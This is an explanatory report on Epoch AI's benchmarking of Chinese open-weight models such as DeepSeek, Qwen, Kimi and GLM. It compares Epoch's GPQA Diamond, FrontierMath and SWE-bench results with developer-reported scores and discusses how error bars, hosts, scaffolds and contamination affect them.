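# Epoch AI's tests of Chinese open-weight models, compared with the scores their developers report

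## How does Epoch AI test a Chinese open-weight model?

Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies the development of artificial intelligence. It runs AI models through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a known way of marking the answers. It publishes the results in the Benchmarking Hub, a free online database it opened in November 2024. The Hub covers models from around the world, including those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

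Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers a model computes with) for anyone to download and run. These models are very large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in preview in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 865 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A few Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service or its partners.

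Chinese developers, like American ones, publish their own benchmark scores with each new model, and observers disagree about how far to trust them. Moonshot, for example, published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which the American company Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) objected that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work and that none was a serious test of mathematics, where Epoch's first results put K3 behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was good but wanted to correct for its "overperformance on benchmarks".

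Epoch AI's tests address two complaints about the scores developers report. The first is that nobody else can reproduce a score, which an outsider can check by rerunning the same public test. The second is that a score is accurate but makes the model look better than it is on other tasks, perhaps because the test questions got into its training data. Checking this requires questions the developer has never seen. Epoch mainly uses GPQA Diamond, a public science test, and FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics test.

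### Epoch's own runs and collected results

The Hub includes both Epoch AI's own test results and external results, which Epoch takes from official leaderboards or primary sources and keeps in a separate database. Epoch publishes the settings for its own runs and, in most cases, every answer the model gave. For external results, it relies on whoever ran the test.

The table shows how 59 benchmarks were divided in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which lists the tests used to calculate its overall capability index. The total counts the old and revised versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks.

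| Source of the scores | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own runs | 13 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (two versions), FrontierMath Tier 4 (two versions), MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025, SimpleQA Verified, SWE-bench Verified, Chess Puzzles, MirrorCode, Mystery Game Puzzles, Earthborne Rangers |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | Among them ARC-AGI-1 and 2, Humanity's Last Exam, METR Time Horizons, SimpleBench, WeirdML, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Aider Polyglot, GDPval, OSWorld |
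| Developers' own reports | 14 | Among them MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, WinoGrande, Cybench |

Epoch keeps adding tests, and the Hub has some not on this list. One is Epoch's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026.

A Chinese model's entry in the Hub is an independent check on its developer's claims only where Epoch or another outside evaluator ran the test. In the bottom row, the Hub only repeats what developers reported. The middle row is mixed. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum analysis of where the scores for 17 benchmarks came from, found that SimpleBench and METR's time horizons each came from one outside evaluator that tested every model in the same way, while Terminal-Bench accepted submissions made with varying software.

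### A GPQA Diamond run

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Epoch runs it with Inspect, an open-source program from the British government that sends questions to a model, records the replies and marks them. Epoch moved its testing to Inspect in an overhaul that it described in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), and used DeepSeek's R1 model to show what the new public logs looked like.

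The code, in the version posted by tadamcz, in *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*, is short. For each question the program takes the correct answer and the three wrong ones, shuffles them and letters them A to D. It puts the question and options into a fixed prompt, in which Epoch asks the model to think step by step and to finish with a line consisting of the word "ANSWER", a colon and one letter. The model gets no worked examples and no general instructions beforehand. Inspect then compares the letter on the last line with the letter of the correct option, and the reply earns one point or none. The whole test runs 16 times, which makes 3,168 replies per model. (Epoch calls its published code extremely close to what it actually runs, though not always identical.)

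Epoch leaves the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, at the default of the service it is using. One widely used evaluation program sets it to 0 and another to 0.5, and their prompts differ as well. These choices probably matter little here. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

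The answer format can matter more, at least for weak models. A reply that contains the right answer in the wrong format scores zero, so a low score may reflect a failure to follow instructions as well as a lack of knowledge. Yi-34B-Chat, an older Chinese model, averaged 15% over its 16 runs, while random guessing would have scored about 25%. Epoch attributes this to bad formatting.

At the end Epoch takes the mean of all the scores and works out its standard error, which is a measure of how far the mean would typically stray from the model's true average through chance alone. The method comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Chance enters in two ways. The model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. And the 198 questions are themselves only a sample of all the similar questions that someone could have written, so a different 198 might have suited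 the model better or worse. With *n* questions and *K* runs, the standard error is

√[(V + W/K) / n]

where V is the variance of the model's success rate from one question to another and W is the average variance of its score on a single question from one try to the next.

Suppose a model always gets 99 of the 198 questions right and gets each of the other 99 right half the time. Its average is 75%. Success rates of 1 and 0.5 each lie 0.25 from that average, so V is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. W is 0 for the questions it always gets right and 0.25 for the others, averaging 0.125. The standard error is √(0.1875/198), or about 3.1 percentage points, after a single run and about 1.9 points after 16 runs. Even a thousand runs would hardly reduce it further, because V does not shrink with repetition, so a much smaller error would require more questions.

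Epoch's standard errors on this test are around 2 to 3 points. The Hub draws a bar extending one standard error on either side of each mean. A bar of that length normally contains the true average about two times in three, and a bar twice as long does so about 19 times in 20. If a Chinese developer reports a score 3 points higher than Epoch's, the gap alone is weak evidence of exaggeration.

### FrontierMath

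Epoch can use GPQA Diamond to check whether a reported score is reproducible, but the questions are online, so any developer could train on them, deliberately or not. FrontierMath mostly avoids this because Epoch had mathematicians write new problems for it and has kept nearly all of them unpublished.

One of the few public problems, reprinted in *Supplementary Data 2 Sample Problems in FrontierMath*, is about the order of a number modulo a prime. The order is the smallest positive power to which the number must be raised to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by the prime. (The order of 2 modulo 7 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.) The problem defines a modified version of this order and asks for the share of all primes for which the modified order of 2 is larger than that of 3. The answer is that share multiplied by a million and rounded down. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson,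 2024) explains that answers of this kind suit the purpose because a program can check them and a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing them.

The problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, there have been 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4 since 12 June 2026, when Epoch corrected or removed many faulty ones. Ten of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and two of those in Tier 4 are public. Unless Epoch states otherwise, its scores refer to the private problems, of which there are 285 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 41 in Tier 4.

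A run looks quite different from one on GPQA Diamond. The model works on a problem over many steps and can write and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It then submits a small Python function called answer(), which takes no input and returns the solution, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct solution earns one point, and a wrong one or a failure to submit earns nothing, with no partial credit. Epoch asks the model to explain its reasoning but does not grade the explanation.

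The model can also use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message. Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 after noticing that models increasingly ran out of tokens. It reran only a selection of recent strong models, so older FrontierMath scores may come from tests with the lower limit.

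Tier 4 scores are imprecise because the tier has few problems. If a model solves about half of 41 problems in a single run, its score has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. Anyone can read the full logs of a GPQA Diamond run, but Epoch shows FrontierMath logs only for the public problems.

### Where the private questions go

To test a model, Epoch has to send its questions to the computer running the model. If that computer belongs to the model's developer, the developer could store the questions and later train on them. Epoch can't avoid this risk with a closed model, but it can with an open-weight model, because other companies, known as hosts, run the same parameters on their own servers and sell access. Epoch's staff say that developers' own services often give weaker guarantees of data security than hosts do, which is why evaluators may avoid those services for private benchmarks.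 Using a host protects the questions only if the host keeps its promise not to store them. The evaluator METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, takes the same precaution with Chinese models.

In its late 2025 runs, Epoch accessed DeepSeek's models through Fireworks and the other Chinese models through Together, both American hosts. According to the notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch first found that DeepSeek-V3.2 did equally well on public benchmarks through Fireworks and through DeepSeek's own service. But so many requests to Fireworks failed that Epoch used a random sample of 100 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 instead of the full set, retrying each until it went through. The smaller sample makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large but doesn't bias the score. As of November 2026, Epoch's page on the revised FrontierMath doesn't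 list hosts for any model.

This policy treats Chinese and American models unequally. A host can introduce faults that lower a model's score, and this risk does not apply to a closed American model tested through its developer's service. Comparing hosts on public questions first, as Epoch did for DeepSeek-V3.2, should catch serious faults but could miss subtle ones. Epoch's capability index also protects somewhat against such faults, because it uses the highest score when a model has results from several hosts.

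### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of Epoch AI's benchmarking, while dedicated grants and commissions fund certain projects. OpenAI, whose models FrontierMath is meant to measure, commissioned the benchmark's original 300 problems and owns them. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admitted that it had not been open enough about this arrangement, which many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about. OpenAI has the statements of all 300 problems and the solutions to all but 50.

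OpenAI has access to less of Tier 4, which it commissioned later. In October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch was withholding the other 20 problems and their solutions. Epoch has since removed seven Tier 4 problems and has not updated these figures on its page for the revised version. Epoch has said that OpenAI agreed not to train on the material, but the agreement was verbal, and commenters on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* did not find that very reassuring.

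The little evidence available does not suggest that the access helped. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved eight of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once in two runs in October 2025. It solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never received (25%) and three of the 28 that it had (11%). The sample is too small for the difference to mean much, but a model that had memorised solutions would have done better on the problems OpenAI had received.

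OpenAI's access to the questions and answers cannot have raised a Chinese model's score, because no Chinese developer has comparable access. If it helped OpenAI's models, it would make the gap between them and the Chinese models look too large. Comparisons with Anthropic's or Google's models do not have this problem, because under its contract Epoch may not give the questions and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

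## Do Epoch's runs reproduce the scores that Chinese developers report?

Epoch AI's runs reproduce the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, at least for the two Chinese models in a comparison it made in 2025. Scores match less reliably on programming tests, because they depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In one case, Epoch's result was almost 25 points below DeepSeek's.

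### The 2025 comparison

For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested on GPQA Diamond and looked up the score the developer had published in a paper, a blog post or the model's documentation. The French company Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Developer | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | z |
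|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba (China) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic (US) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
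| Mistral Large 2407 | Mistral (France) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column is the result of a z-test, which expresses the gap between two scores as a multiple of the standard error. For the Chinese models the sums are:

DeepSeek R1: (71.5 − 71.7) / 3.2 = −0.06

Qwen 3: (71.1 − 70.7) / 2.7 = 0.15

Epoch follows the usual convention that a gap is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which means a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as DeepSeek's about 95% of the time, and one at least as large as Alibaba's about 88%. None of the eight developers' gaps came near the threshold, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

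The two Chinese gaps are also the smallest in the table. All five American developers reported scores 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than Epoch measured. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Epoch's own set-up may lower scores slightly, but the table gives no reason to suspect the Chinese developers of inflating scores more than the American ones.

Epoch also considered whether developers had inflated their scores by having a model answer each question many times and counting only the most common answer, and found no evidence that any had. Take the imaginary model from the previous section, which always gets half the questions right and gets each of the others right half the time. If its wrong answers are spread over the three other options, the most common answer will nearly always be correct, and counting only that answer would raise its score from 75% towards 100%. Epoch averages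 over every attempt, so Epoch's score for the model would stay at 75%.

### What the comparison could miss

The standard error for R1 is 3.2 points, so a gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 6.3 points. DeepSeek could have claimed almost 78% for R1 without a significant gap. For Qwen 3 the threshold is about 5.3 points, so Alibaba could have claimed almost 76%.

The test is more lenient than it needs to be. Epoch's standard error includes variation from the choice of questions, but the developers used the same 198 questions as Epoch, so that variation affects both scores equally and cancels out. Only the variation between runs remains. For the imaginary model, this gives a standard error of 0.6 points after 16 runs, against 1.9 points when the choice of questions is included. A gap of about 2 points would then be significant if the developer had also averaged 16 runs,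 or about 5 points if it had run the benchmark only once. The gaps for R1 and Qwen 3 are 0.2 and 0.4 points, which are not significant in either case.

A more serious limit is that Epoch AI's 2025 comparison includes only one model per developer, so it can miss mismatches in a developer's other models. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, but Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points (z = 3.3). Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because developers often do not publish their prompts and temperatures. The 2025 comparison does not include this mismatch because the Anthropic model it uses is Opus 4.1. It would also miss a mismatch in any of the many other models that DeepSeek and Alibaba have each released.

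### Why a contaminated score also reproduces

A rerun on public questions cannot show whether a model learned the answers in training. Suppose a model could answer about 70% of the 198 questions without having seen the answers, but its training data included the answers to 40 of them. It would have got 28 of those 40 right anyway, so it gains 12 correct answers and its score rises to about 76%. The developer reports 76%, and Epoch also gets 76% when it runs the same model on the same questions. The z-score is zero, but the model would still score about 70% on new questions of the same kind.

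Researchers call this contamination, and Epoch AI warns that it may inflate the scores in its Hub. The match for R1 and Qwen 3 is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek and Alibaba accurately reported how their models did on these 198 questions, but it isn't evidence of how the models would do on others.

### Models released in 2026

Epoch's comparison covers models released from 2023 to 2025, so it doesn't check later scores, such as the 93.5% on GPQA Diamond that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, quotes from Moonshot's documentation for Kimi K3. Epoch's capability index includes the newer models DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2, but a model can qualify with scores on four benchmarks, even if Epoch ran none of them itself.

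CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026 at its maximum reasoning effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. The model scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 90.1% that SemiAnalysis lists as DeepSeek's own figure at the same setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, CAISI measured 74% and DeepSeek reported 80.6%.

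The difference more likely arose from how the two organisations ran the programming test than from CAISI's copy of the model. That copy is unlikely to have been faulty, since a fault that took 6 or 7 points off the programming score would probably have lowered the science score too.

### Faults at the host

Epoch looked into the causes of such differences in *Why benchmarking is hard*, including the choice of host for an open-weight model. To measure its effect, Epoch ran GPQA Diamond on GLM-4.6, two versions of Kimi K2, one version of Qwen3, and OpenAI's gpt-oss through a range of hosts, keeping everything else constant. It ran the test four times for each combination of model and host, fewer than usual, to save money. If a request failed, Epoch retried it up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed.

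Every model's score varied with the host, though by differing amounts. Epoch found several causes:

- Some hosts turned requests away because too many were arriving at once. This was especially common with GLM-4.6 when Epoch reached the hosts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many of them (and that paid for the use of its platform in the experiment).
- Some sent back empty answers, or answers that broke off partway.
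- Some cut answers off at a lower number of tokens than they advertised. Others openly set a limit too low for the test. Gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA Diamond questions, and Epoch dropped the hosts that allowed less.
- One host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the setting for how hard gpt-oss should think, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

A few answers also ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens.

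Marking failed requests as wrong answers lowers an unreliable host's score even though the model is no less capable. If a model would normally score 80% and a host fails to answer one question in ten, the score drops to 72%. Epoch chose this rule because it wanted to compare hosts. It does not use the rule for the Hub, where it makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes a score, except in extreme cases. That should deal with refused requests. An answer that breaks off is harder to catch, because the marking program may receive it as an ordinary reply that lacks a final letter.

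Hosts did noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than the more established Qwen3. Epoch says this fits a general pattern in which new models come out with bugs that disappear over time. But independent evaluators want to test a model as soon as possible after its release, when hosts are most likely to serve it badly. An early outside score for a Chinese model may therefore be too low.

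According to Epoch, evaluators find a sound host by experimenting until they can replicate known scores. This makes agreement somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because evaluators have a reason to try another host after a low score but not after the expected one. Still, nearly all the faults that Epoch found reduce scores, and a model that reaches 71% through any honest host is capable of that score.

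Even the format of the requests can affect scores. Most hosts accept Chat Completions, a format that OpenAI introduced, but it does not always support everything a model can do. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 points higher through MiniMax's own interface than through Chat Completions on tau-bench, a test in which a model deals with a simulated user. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format.

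### The effect of scaffolds

Hosts can explain a low score on any test, but the scaffold usually matters more on agentic tests, in which the model works through a task in many steps. The best-studied example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the unrepaired code and a description of the problem, and it must change the code so that a set of tests passes. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

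The largest mismatch with a Chinese developer's score is on SWE-bench Verified. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an Epoch report, gives a score of 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528, an updated version of R1, while DeepSeek reported 57.6%. Epoch used tools from SWE-Agent, a scaffold in which the model must decide which files to open and what to edit. DeepSeek used Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to call Epoch's tools at all, which counted as failing the task, and R1 may have been one of them. The choice of scaffold also mattered for an American model, GPT-4o, which scored 23% with SWE-Agent and 33.2% with Agentless.

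On 12 February 2026, Epoch introduced version 2.0.0 of its SWE-bench Verified run, with a better scaffold and new token limits, and retested the most important models. Their scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The model now works in a simple loop, taking one action and seeing the result before the next. It has a command line and two editing tools like those Anthropic and OpenAI use. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its computers. It also blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history so that models cannot look up the human programmers' fix.

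The upgrade did not close the gap with developers' figures. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's scaffold, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI had reported.

| Model | Developer's score | Outside score | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 57.6% | 33% | Epoch, 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 68% | Epoch, 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6% | 74% | CAISI, 2026 |

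The gaps for the two 2026 runs are similar, about 8 points for an American model and about 7 for a Chinese one. The lower score doesn't refute the higher one in either case, because a score on an agentic test depends on both the model and the scaffold, and an outsider would have to use the developer's scaffold to refute its score. Developers naturally choose a scaffold that suits their model. Moonshot AI says in its notes to *Kimi K3* that it ran K3 in its own Kimi Code software on two such tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ProgramBench. For Terminal-Bench, it gave each competing model its best reported score in any scaffold. This is fair to rivals but makes the figures hard for an outsider to rerun as a set.

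An evaluator can compare models more directly by running them all in the same scaffold. Vals AI, an American testing company, did so in its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). As of 1 September 2026, an August version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.4%, GLM-5.3 95.4% and Kimi K3 93.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 97%. On these figures, the best Chinese models had practically caught up.

Scores this high may be reproducible and still mean little. All the problems and their solutions are public, half the problems date from 2020 or earlier, and Brand and Denain thought it safe to assume that every current model had trained on the projects they come from. OpenAI, which had helped to create the test, stopped using it in February 2026 and called it increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had examined the problems that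 models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct repairs.

If roughly one problem in six can reject a correct fix, it should be hard for a model working only from the description to score far above 84%. The score could be higher if some correct fixes pass a faulty test by chance, or if an evaluator corrects or removes the bad problems. A model that has memorized the original fix will also pass the faulty tests, whether its developer is Chinese or American.

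## How do Chinese models score on questions they are unlikely to have seen?

Chinese models are usually further behind the US frontier on private tests than on public ones. On FrontierMath, the best of them were about seven months behind in late 2025, and Kimi K3 was at least that far behind in July 2026. The reason is harder to establish, because private tests also differ from public ones in their subjects and in how evaluators run them.

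### FrontierMath before the corrections

In late 2025, Epoch AI tested several Chinese open-weight models on the original version of FrontierMath. Their best scores on Tiers 1 to 3 were about the same as those of frontier models seven months earlier. On the harder Tier 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 (Thinking) solved one of the 48 problems, and the other Chinese models solved none. The record at the time was 19%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

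Solving one problem out of 48 is too little evidence to estimate how far a model lags, because a model able to solve 5% of such problems would solve at most one about 30% of the time. But the gap with Gemini 3 Pro was real, since a model that good would almost never do so badly.

US models soon moved further ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%, as Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

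### The June 2026 corrections

Many of the problems turned out to be faulty. In May 2026, Epoch posted a warning on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the changes that Epoch made on 12 June:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
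|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch therefore changed or removed 147 problems, or 42% of the original set.

Errors like these can lower a good model's score. If a problem is misstated, a model may solve it as written and still fail, because the stored answer is for the problem the author intended. In January 2026, Epoch found that several models had been marked wrong on a public problem for correctly answering a misstated question. A model that solved every sound problem but failed every faulty one would have scored 58% on the original benchmark.

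All models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Some of the rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on Tier 4 came from a better model and some from better questions, so the difference between the two scores is not a measure of progress.

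### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about a month after the corrections. It scored about 39% on Tier 4 (16 of the 41 private problems), according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, which uses Epoch's data. The gap between K3 and Fable 5 is more than five times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

| Model | Country | FrontierMath version | Tier 4 score |
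|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | Original | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Thinking) | China | Original | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | US | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | US | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | US | Corrected | 88% |
| Kimi K3 | China | Corrected | 39% |

K3 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in Epoch's first results, as scaling01 noted, though a reader who ignored the version column would conclude that K3 was clearly better than GPT-5.2 Pro and slightly better than GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch dates GPT-5.2 Pro to 11 December 2025, so the frontier had passed K3's level at least seven months before K3 came out. FrontierMath results show no sign that the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026.

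But Chinese models did improve a great deal over that period. Even if DeepSeek-V3.2 had solved all 12 of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch corrected, as well as the one it did solve, it would have scored 13 of 41, or 32%, which is still below K3's score. The corrections alone therefore can't account for the rise from 2% to 39%.

### Moonshot's launch table

Moonshot AI itself wrote that K3's overall performance trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the models that scored near 90% on Tier 4. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published at K3's launch, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, which makes its Tier 4 result look odd, but Opus 4.8 was weaker than the other two models.

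The subjects are different too. By scaling01's count, Moonshot's table had eight coding tests and three tests of reasoning and knowledge, in addition to the vision and agentic tests. The tests closest to mathematics were MathVision, which uses pictures, and GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two general tests with some mathematical content. K3 could therefore be weak at research mathematics even if every figure in the table is accurate.

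The FrontierMath result is therefore a good reason not to read the table as proof that K3 had caught up in general. It isn't evidence that Moonshot inflated any score, or that K3 would score lower on private coding tasks.

Other outside results suggest that K3's strengths were not limited to questions it had seen before. It took first place in Code Arena: Frontend, where people rate the web pages that models build, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. It also came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office-type tasks run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models.

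Two newer Chinese models have also advanced mainly in coding and agentic work. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, which means training the existing model further. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* judges that GLM-5.3's reported scores put it more or less at the frontier of agentic coding. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026, is likewise a further-trained K3. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. K3's own results differed between coding and mathematics, so neither model's coding gains are a good guide to how it would do on FrontierMath.

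### Furniture assembly

Epoch has also tested visual and spatial reasoning. One of its researchers had thought AI was worse at this than at reasoning about text. At a staff retreat, Epoch's team laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product, gave AI models the manual, and asked them in which step each piece first appeared.

The later benchmark uses 60 photographs from three furniture builds. The model has to find assembly mistakes, such as a bracket facing the wrong way (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up*, 2026). To do so, it must work out the three-dimensional structure from a flat image and compare it with the correct design. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led.

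Open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The best score had risen by about 5 points a month, so at a steady pace seven months would correspond to about 36 points. With 60 photographs, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lag in months is also rough. The lag is for open-weight models from every country, although most of the leading ones are Chinese.

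Few developers are likely to have trained a model to check photographs of half-built furniture. Chinese models lag by about as much on this test as they did on FrontierMath in late 2025, although the two tests have little in common. The FrontierMath lag is therefore less likely to be only a weakness in mathematics.

### Private and public tests compared

The broadest comparison is in the LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, which the maintainers of WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, published in 2026, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was new. They took most of their data from Epoch's Hub and used eight private benchmarks and nine public ones:

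- **Private:** FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, FrontierMath Tier 4, WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR Time Horizons, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2.
- **Public:** GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

For most benchmarks, they set a threshold at every 5 percentage points and counted the months between the releases of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to cross several thresholds, and DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to cross them, so the gap for each is 4.3 months.

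Some benchmarks lacked results for important models, so the maintainers rejected a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements. The maintainers overruled some of them, always to include a data point. About 110 data points remained.

Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and then grew. Including only Chinese open-weight models gave nearly the same results for the period since July 2024.

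These figures are somewhat higher than the lag of the newest model. Suppose closed models reach 10% on a test in January and 15% in June, and in October an open-weight model jumps from below 10% to 17%. The method records gaps of nine and four months, although the new model is only about four months behind. One reader objected that the method had, for this reason, counted Kimi K2.5 as ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2. The maintainers replied that a ten-month gap had existed and that counting it made present figures comparable with past ones.

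### Do developers train towards public tests?

The maintainers suggested that open-weight developers fail to remove all test questions from their training data, train their models to do well on known tests, or both. Closed developers can do the same, so this explains the difference only if open-weight developers gain more on public tests. The difference could also have several other causes.

Poor service from hosts would make the measured gap on private tests too large, because evaluators rely on hosts mainly for those tests. Even a small loss of score can matter in an analysis of thresholds. If a model just misses a threshold, reaching it has to wait for the next release, which may be months away.

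Hosting faults are a poor explanation for K3's result, though. A fault would have had to spoil more than half of K3's correct answers to lower its score from Fable 5's level to 39%. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights the day after the launch, so Epoch's first results probably did not come from an independent host.

**OpenAI's access to FrontierMath** would also inflate the private gap if it helped OpenAI's models, but later results, including GPT-5 Pro's, give little sign that it did. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of those Epoch had withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fable 5 led both parts of the corrected benchmark in June 2026, although Anthropic had no such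 access.

The two ARC-AGI tests have a similar problem, because their organisers have sent some of the questions to closed developers' services. Including FrontierMath, half of the eight private benchmarks may therefore favour closed models somewhat.

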